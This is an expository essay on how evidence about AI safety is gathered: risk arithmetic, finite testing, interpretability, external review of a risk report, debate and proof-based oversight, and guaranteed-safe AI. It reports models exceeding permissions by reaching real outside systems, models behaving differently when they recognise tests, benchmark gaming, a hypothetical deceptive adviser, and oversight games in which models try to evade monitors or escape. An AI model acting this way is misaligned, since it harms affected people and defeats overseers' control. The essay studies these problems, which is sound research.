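The critic who raised the example of cows also doubted that the argument establishes impossibility. The critic said that whether a mind can manage its own side effects might depend on the mind and the world, and that machines could use the rest of the solar system instead of the Earth. The critic thought the argument shows at most that building such machinery would be unwise. Ellen answered that some machines would stay on Earth even if others left, and that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. Another reader thought Ellen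 had asserted more than proved that evolution would overwhelm control. Ellen replied with the comparison in premise 8.

That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because one response can deal with many disturbances, even though selection may act through far more effects than any controller can measure. Nor does the controller have to trace every cause. Anything that kills everyone must eventually affect something people need, such as air, water, food or temperature, and instruments can measure those directly. Ellen concedes that machinery could measure and control temperature and pressure, but says that countless other conditions matter too. A slow poison might indeed go unnoticed until it was too late. How likely that is depends on chemistry, instruments and the speed of repair, so it can't be determined by a theorem about the number of effects.

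### How small chances add up

Even a tiny chance of failure can make disaster almost certain if it recurs often enough. Suppose each replacement or modification is a step, and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe if none has happened before. The chance of getting through ten million steps is

(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.000045

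so the chance of catastrophe is about 99.995%. With one step a day for 500 years, it would be about 17%.

But the chance per step may fall. If it starts at one in a million and halves at every step, the total can't exceed

10<sup>−6</sup> × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

or two in a million, however long the machinery runs. What matters is whether the chances have a finite sum. If they do, and no single step is certain to fail, the machinery has some chance of lasting forever without a catastrophe. If the sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the end.

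| Chance of catastrophe at step n | Within ten million steps | Over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Always one in a million | 99.995% | Certain |
| One in a million, divided by n | 0.0017% | Certain |
| One in a million, halved at each step | Less than 0.0002% | Less than 0.0002% |

In the second case, catastrophe is certain eventually, but its probability stays below one half for a number of steps that has more than 300,000 digits. A proof that the risk approaches certainty would therefore be no use for estimating the risk over the next 500 years unless it also showed how fast the risk grows.

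Ellen's stronger claim requires the chances of catastrophe at each step to have an infinite sum, and that sum to grow quickly enough to matter within centuries. The eight premises give reasons to think that a catastrophe is possible at any step, but they don't set a minimum probability for it, and Landry's figure of 500 years is an estimate that doesn't follow from them. The weaker claim requires only that nobody can establish a low limit on the total.

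The chance falls only if the machinery becomes more reliable as it changes, for instance by adding independent checkers. If each checker misses half of the dangerous changes that reach it, adding two checkers every time the number of steps doubles will make the chance fall like 1/n<sup>2</sup>, which has a finite sum. By step ten million, this takes only about 47 extra checkers. The calculation fails if the checkers share a blind spot. If one dangerous change in a thousand is of a kind that none of them can recognise, adding checkers can never reduce the risk below a thousandth of what it would be without any. Proofs have the same weakness if they all rely on one mistaken assumption about the hardware or the outside world. Ellen expects learning machinery to keep producing faults of kinds that its safeguards can't recognise, and if that happens often enough, the risk per step will not fall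 towards zero.

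## What finite tests can and cannot show

Most of what developers know about the reliability of their AI systems comes from tests, not proofs. A company could give its agent thousands of jobs on a copy of its servers and count how often the agent destroys a customer record. If it never does, the company can use statistics to calculate, under certain assumptions, how strongly that result supports the agent's reliability.

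### Three million clean trials

Suppose the agent fails each job with probability p, independently of the other jobs. The chance of n jobs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

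A hundred clean jobs give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs about three million clean jobs. At ten minutes each, they would take 57 years on one server or three weeks on a thousand. If one job fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n for n jobs, so the company would need about 4.7 million jobs in all. The bound never reaches zero. At a failure rate of one in a million, an agent that does a million jobs a day would fail about once a day.

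The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test series would contain no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. How confident the company should be of that also depends on what it had reason to believe before the tests.

### When the assumptions fail

The three million jobs might consist of 3,000 tasks, each repeated 1,000 times with slightly different wording. If the agent either always or never fails at a given task, the repetitions add no information. The company then has only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in a thousand.

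Real failures can cluster in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. All four came from tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation without it. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but only 9.2 million of them had shown enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Dividing the four cases by all the transcripts gives a failure rate below one in a hundred million, which understates the risk in tests with that misconfiguration.

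The bound also holds only if the tests catch every failure. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four cases because it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained the fourth. If the company's tests catch only half of the agent's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the agent works under the same conditions in use as in testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The failure rate depends heavily on the task, the permissions and the safeguards, so neither 21% nor one in a hundred million is the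 rate for Claude models in general.

Even a small amount of unfamiliar work can cause more failures than all the familiar work. If one job in a thousand is of a kind that the tests left out, and the agent fails half of those jobs, its overall failure rate is one in 2,000 despite three million clean trials. An update can have the same effect, because the old results come from a system that the company no longer uses.

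Tests also lose value when developers train on them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the benchmarks that AI companies report. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, and Großmann warns that this can inflate their safety scores.

The company can avoid some of these problems by drawing its test jobs at random from the agent's actual work and replaying them on a copy of the servers. The results would then apply to the agent's current work, though perhaps not to the work it does next year.

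### Different rules, identical behaviour

Some uncertainty remains however many trials the company runs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in actual use. One version of the agent avoids lava, while another relies on the guardrails. Both cross safely in every test and behave differently only when the guardrails are missing.

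The theorem behind the example has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The rules that the system might be following include some that depend on signs of being in a test.
3. Two of these rules produce the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test confined to those situations can distinguish the two rules. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's responses. These probabilities are the same under both rules, so each possible record is as likely under one rule as under the other. More tests in the same situations would not help, but a test in a different situation might.

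The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The second is hardly needed for the proof and mainly explains how such pairs of rules might arise. The theorem does not show whether training produces a dangerous rule of this kind. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says that tests remain useful for finding faults and reducing risk.

Suppose that, before testing, the company thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent reliably protects the records, a 9% chance that it is careless and sometimes deletes them, and a 1% chance that it protects them in every situation the tests cover but not in some others. A long series of clean tests practically rules out carelessness. The chance that something is wrong falls from 10% to 1/91, or about 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce it further. The remaining risk depends on the company's original estimate of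 1%.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, and let I be the information, in bits, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If tests and real jobs are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the observations carry no such information, the agent must behave the same way in both settings. This supports the plan to replay randomly chosen real jobs. But the replays must match the real jobs very closely, because even 0.005 bits of information is enough for the bound to allow a difference of ten percentage points.

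### Does the argument prove too much?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes much further in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, where he calls AI alignment "a fool's errand". In his example, a language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth only until the start of 2026, when it gains power over humanity, and then to lie. All the data from before that date fit both rules equally well, so Arvan concludes that no research can reveal whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. That date has passed, but the same argument can be made with a later one.

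The same reasoning would undermine physics. Every observation so far fits the law of gravity, but also fits the rule that gravity works normally until some future date and then reverses. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this puzzle with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet we still expect those examined later to be green.

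The argument applies to people too, since an honest bookkeeper has the same record as one who plans to steal once given sole control of the accounts. Arvan accepts the comparison and says that we can align AI adequately only as we align people, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour and encourage good. But deterrence also relies on predictions. We expect the police to go on enforcing the law and people to go on fearing prison, and neither follows logically from their past behaviour. If past behaviour is good enough evidence for those predictions, it might also be good enough for some predictions about AI.

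Arvan's second rule is more plausible than a sudden reversal of gravity next Tuesday. We know of no reason for gravity to change then, but a system with aims that its developers would reject has a reason to behave well until it can safely pursue them. We also have long experience of what people do when they gain power, whereas, as Arvan points out, no language model has ever had power over humanity. How plausible his rule is depends on what training tends to produce, which we can't learn by counting the rules that fit the data.

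The argument also concerns only what a model would do if it could. If the agent's account has no right to delete customer records, the agent cannot delete them under either rule. Research might also be able to tell the two rules apart. If two models would respond differently to the same input, their weights or the software around them must differ, and a researcher might find the difference. With Agarwal's threshold classifier, for example, tests of outputs could miss a difference that was obvious from the parameters.

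### Reading the neurons

A language model's weights are only numbers, so finding a rule in them requires a way to interpret them. One approach is to study individual neurons, small units that each respond to certain patterns in the text and influence the model's output in a particular way. Researchers long thought this was hopeless because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Instead, they often trained a second model to separate these mixed responses and studied the second model.

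Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as two poles.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated text started with one job and took on neighbouring ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

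Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to help write short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, Qwen's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

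In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions about what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

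These results make inspection look much more promising than it did a few years ago, but they don't yet let anyone exclude a hidden rule. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% would leave 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands. The average increase in error of 2.9% doesn't exclude a hidden rule either, because a rule that matters in one job in a million has almost no effect on the average. Even if researchers understood every neuron separately, they would have to understand how the neurons work together in rare situations to exclude a rule that applies only then.

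Larger models may take more work to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Other researchers doubt the broader claim that AI models may be easier to understand. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier to Understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

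Inspection is already more useful for finding a problem than for showing there is none. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing models' neurons before and after extra training helped auditors discover hidden behaviours the training had introduced. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In theory, a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection could detect.

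*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of understanding models completely. The team now prioritises monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, developers will learn less from what models write and depend more on evidence from inside them.

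### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer combines such evidence. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

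METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

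When nobody can identify a model's inner rule, it is natural to rely on limited capability, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whichever rule it follows. But this reassurance lasts only until the models improve, and Anthropic itself says that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, after receiving much more access, METR reviewed the report's section on AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

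The October reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

A verdict of "low risk" is weak evidence if the reviewers would probably have reached it even if the risk were higher. Suppose they would give this verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher. The verdict then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.6. Asking the same reviewers to reassess the same evidence would hardly raise those odds further. They would need evidence that is likely to look different when the risk is higher.

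## When a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. As models improve, their overseers will more often have to judge work they could not have done themselves. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as enabling a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model. An overseer who could not have produced the right answer may be unable to tell it from a wrong one that looks just as good.

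### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone supplies 300 names, a simple program can check whether each of the 44,850 pairs are friends. This check works regardless of how the names were found or whether the person who supplied them is honest.

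NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and P is the class that a computer can answer quickly by itself. Nobody has proved that they differ, although in November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was 96% confident that they do. Oversight doesn't depend on the answer, because a weak overseer needs evidence that is easy to check, whether or not it is hard to find. If P equalled NP, people could efficiently find any reasonably short formal proof, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), and they could still check proofs as easily as before.

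Short evidence may exist for only one side of a question. For example, nobody knows of any short evidence that would always confirm an AI system's report that no group of 300 mutual friends exists. Many safety claims, such as "no input makes the agent delete the records", are also negative, and confirming one may take a very long proof.

### Proofs that no person has read

Even a very long proof can be easy to check by computer. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in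 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical account, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on why the author chose a step, where the argument is going, or how capable the author is. Even a deceptive AI system would have to supply a valid proof to pass.

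Checking a proof also takes far less time than writing one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole 17-million-line proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, we multiply together one number from each row, no two from the same column, and add up the products for every possible choice. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs in front of half the products, and a shortcut makes it easy to compute. The new proofs show that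 the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. The result does not settle P versus NP.

Three days later, no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). But people could already rely on it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Lean certified both companies' proofs to a level considerably beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal article, although he understood little of their techniques so far. This is the clearest case of a weaker overseer successfully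 checking a stronger system.

### What people still have to check

People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right claim. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests to an AI-written proof:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
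4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The third test matters because an author can change what a statement means by redefining its terms. If someone defined "positive whole number" so that there were none, Fermat's theorem would be trivially true. To rule this out, the reviewers wrote the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's community library. Two programs then confirmed that the AI-written proof established that statement. People therefore had to read only that one line and the definitions it depends on, and could leave the other 17 million lines to the programs.

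Skipping these tests can mislead people even if nobody intends to deceive them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than it does. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, likewise thinks the main danger is a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean, not a bug in Lean.

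Proof checkers do have bugs, however. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding them that year, and that there was a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, since two programs by different authors are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36 checkers. Breitner also wrote one with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

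A company can ask for a formal proof that a program never sends a delete command to the database, but before it can ask for a proof that a report is fair or a plan is wise, someone has to define "fair" and "wise" in the proof checker's language.

### Debate between AI systems

When nobody can write a formal statement, a person has to be the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may reach the right answer even if unable to find those mistakes alone.

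Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on an analogy with complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm stands in for the judge. A judge working alone can answer questions in P. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in NP. If two debaters also reply to each other, for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, so it includes negative claims such as "no group of 300 exists". They prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge that always reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

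One of their examples is counting primes. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. Suppose that Alice claims there is one more, and Bob disputes it:

1. Alice splits the range in half and states how many primes each half contains.
2. The judge checks that her two numbers add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two is also wrong.
3. Bob picks a half with a wrong number, and Alice splits it again.
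4. After 40 splits a single number is left. Alice has misstated whether it is prime, and the judge tests it.

The judge has done about 40 additions and tested one number. If Alice had told the truth, every claim would have been correct, and Bob could not have led the judge to an error, whatever he chose.

But Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, so he must be able to count primes in enormous ranges. The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and really oppose each other, and that the judge decides the last small question correctly.

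Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, but in 2023, Michael and colleagues found that it did, using the same set of questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the later team credited longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger gap in knowledge, since their judges could not read the story at all. Debaters in such experiments can quote a text that contains the answer, which greatly helps an honest debater, but such a text often isn't available elsewhere.

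### Cheaper debates

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that debate does not need unlimited computing power in some cases. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is.

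Suppose the company wants to know how many of its 50,000 customer complaints are about billing. One AI system labels every complaint and publishes the labels. A second system also labels them and flags one of the first system's labels as wrong. A manager then reads that one complaint, instead of all 50,000, and decides whether the label is correct.

Checking a stronger system through debate requires a procedure that an honest debater can carry out, in steps that people can judge. People may disagree about a borderline complaint, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to judgements that involve chance. To do this, they have to assume that small changes in the probabilities of individual judgements don't greatly change the final result.

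### Flaws that neither side can find

Many arguments don't follow a procedure that an opponent can repeat. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

In Barnes's example, Alice claims that a huge number N is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A fast test tells Bob that N is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To find it, Bob would have to make progress towards factoring N, which takes far too long if N is large enough. Alice can deceive the judge even if she doesn't know which claim is false herself.

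Here Bob could show the judge the fast test instead, but in other disputes he may have no short argument. The judge then needs a rule for long arguments in which nobody can find a flaw. Accepting them would let Alice win with a false argument, but rejecting them whenever Bob says they must contain a flaw would let him defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) lets Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the false one. If he knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false but can't tell which, he gives each a probability of 99.9%. Alice wins by showing that one of his estimates is badly wrong. She can't do this if she can't tell which claim is false either, so Bob can keep maintaining that N is not prime. He needs about as much computing power as Alice, and doesn't have to factor N.

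This protection also makes some honest arguments harder to win. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%, he is almost right about every one. But if the steps were independent, the argument would have only a 37% chance of being correct (0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.37). The protocol must therefore assume that the honest debater has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence may be stable, but a long chain of deductions is not. This is a minor loss for mathematics, because Lean can check every step, but it matters more for long chains of informal reasoning, which no program can check.

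A judge may not need two debaters. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, if the judge asks random questions that a liar is very unlikely to answer consistently. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient versions of this method to computations that consult an outside source, which could be a person's judgement. Using only one AI system removes the risk that two debaters will cooperate to deceive the judge.

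### Oversight across a capability gap

These theorems say which answers a judge can reach if everyone plays well, but not how often real overseers succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by having language models play games. In each game a "Guard" tries to prevent something and a "Houdini" tries to get past the Guard. From the results Engels and colleagues gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

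p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gives better answers. In their model of this relationship, skill at a game is flat until a player is good enough to understand the game, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the player has nothing left to learn.

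They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only about half the time. The last column of the table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points with the best number of steps.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
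|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides between two debaters | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden faults in a program | Both sides improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | The monitor improves, the AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

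Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates generally fall as the gap between overseer and system grows, though the reasons differ. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better because more of their hidden faults worked, not because they were more likely to get a working fault past the auditor. In Wargames, stronger models were hardly better at escaping, so the low figure mostly reflects how hard the game is for a weak monitor.

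These percentages are not reliable estimates of the chance of keeping control of a real system. Engels and colleagues calculated them from straight lines fitted to the game results, without running the nested process itself. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but one missed deception might make the next easier. The Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to play a villain, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape had worked. The hidden faults were often obvious to humans. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

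In the games, the Guard also has little to rely on except its own judgement, whereas a company can support its auditor with permission settings. The finding that seems most likely to hold outside the games is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

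### Advice that takes years to test

Much valuable work has no formal statement to prove, but people can still check parts of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a legal contract. A lawyer can judge a clause, or see that three clauses conflict once someone points them out. Finding the conflict is the hard part, because a contract with 100 clauses has 161,700 possible groups of three. A debater who finds it can show it to the lawyer in minutes. Some faults will still appear only when something happens that neither party to the contract foresaw.

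Long-range advice is harder to check. Suppose a government asks an AI system how to reform its pensions. Officials can check the arithmetic, the quotations and the legal claims, and a second AI system can point out errors in them. But the debate will eventually depend on questions such as how many people will choose to work past 70 in 2055 under each plan. No judge can look up the answer, and breaking the question into smaller ones produces more forecasts. People also disagree about how much today's workers should pay for tomorrow's pensioners, so there may be no single right answer for the debaters to defend.

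Waiting for the results doesn't help much either. They arrive after decades, and the government sees only what happened under the plan it chose. Luck would obscure the quality of the advice even if results came quickly. Suppose that decisions succeed 50% of the time without the adviser and 60% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the government would need the results of about 150 independent decisions, which would take 150 years at one decision a year.

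The government could instead test the adviser on forecasts that come due within months, and trust its long-range advice if it does well. This is sensible, but it assumes that skill and honesty on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones. A deceptive adviser would have an incentive to forecast next spring accurately, so that the government would trust its misleading advice about 2055.

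## Why a safety proof depends on its specification and world model

A proof that an AI system is safe would spare people from relying on its track record, but it requires a specification of exactly what the system must not do and a model of the world in which it acts. The claim that a program never sends a delete command is about software alone. To prove that an AI system will never poison anyone, engineers would also need a definition of poisoning and a way to predict which of the system's outputs would cause it.

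### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Their approach has three parts:

- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world behaves as the model describes.

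The evidence can be a proof that no violation is possible, an upper limit on the probability of one, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs.

The world model doesn't have to predict everything. If engineers don't know how a person will respond to a machine, the model can include every response they consider possible, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the machine is safe under all of them.

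Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for mistakes in the model. Suppose engineers have proved a controller safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The controller is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If ε is one in a million and the controller acts once a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% over a day but only 55% over a week. Even if the proof is correct, the guarantee weakens with every step that relies on the model.

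The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already made a stronger proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which calls mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They want powerful computer chips to run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with safety rules. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories would also require such proofs, so someone planning a biological attack would be stopped at every stage. People would write the rules with AI's help, and AI would write the programs and the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect that for most of these programs, AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

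Tegmark later described a demonstration of this last step in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, and an automated method turned what the network had learned into Python code. The group then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example and announced a benchmark with a wider range of tasks. Addition is an unusually favourable case because everyone agrees on the right answer and no world model is necessary.

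### A laboratory controller

Suppose an AI system runs chemical reactions in a laboratory, and the liquid in a vessel must never exceed 80 °C. The AI system can ask for heat, but a simple controller decides once a second whether to turn on the heater. The world model makes three assumptions:

1. The temperature sensor is never wrong by more than 1 °C.
2. With the heater on, the liquid warms by at most 2 °C in a second.
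3. With the heater off, the liquid doesn't get warmer.

The controller turns on the heater only if the sensor reads 77 °C or less. In that case the liquid is at most 78 °C, so it can't pass 80 °C within the next second. If the sensor reads more than 77 °C, the heater stays off and the liquid gets no warmer. So if the liquid starts at 80 °C or below, it never exceeds 80 °C, whatever command the AI system sends.

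The proof is correct, but many things can still go wrong:

| What happens | Why the proof doesn't prevent it | What the laboratory could add |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads 10 °C too low | Assumption 1 is false, and the liquid can reach 89 °C | A second sensor |
| A technician fits a stronger heater | Assumption 2 is false | Regular inspections |
| The reaction produces its own heat | Assumption 3 is false | A cooling system and a model of the reaction |
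| The AI system makes a poison at 60 °C | The specification covers only temperature | A list of permitted products |
| A chemist follows the AI system's bad advice in another room | The specification and the model cover only the vessel | A review of its advice before anyone acts on it |

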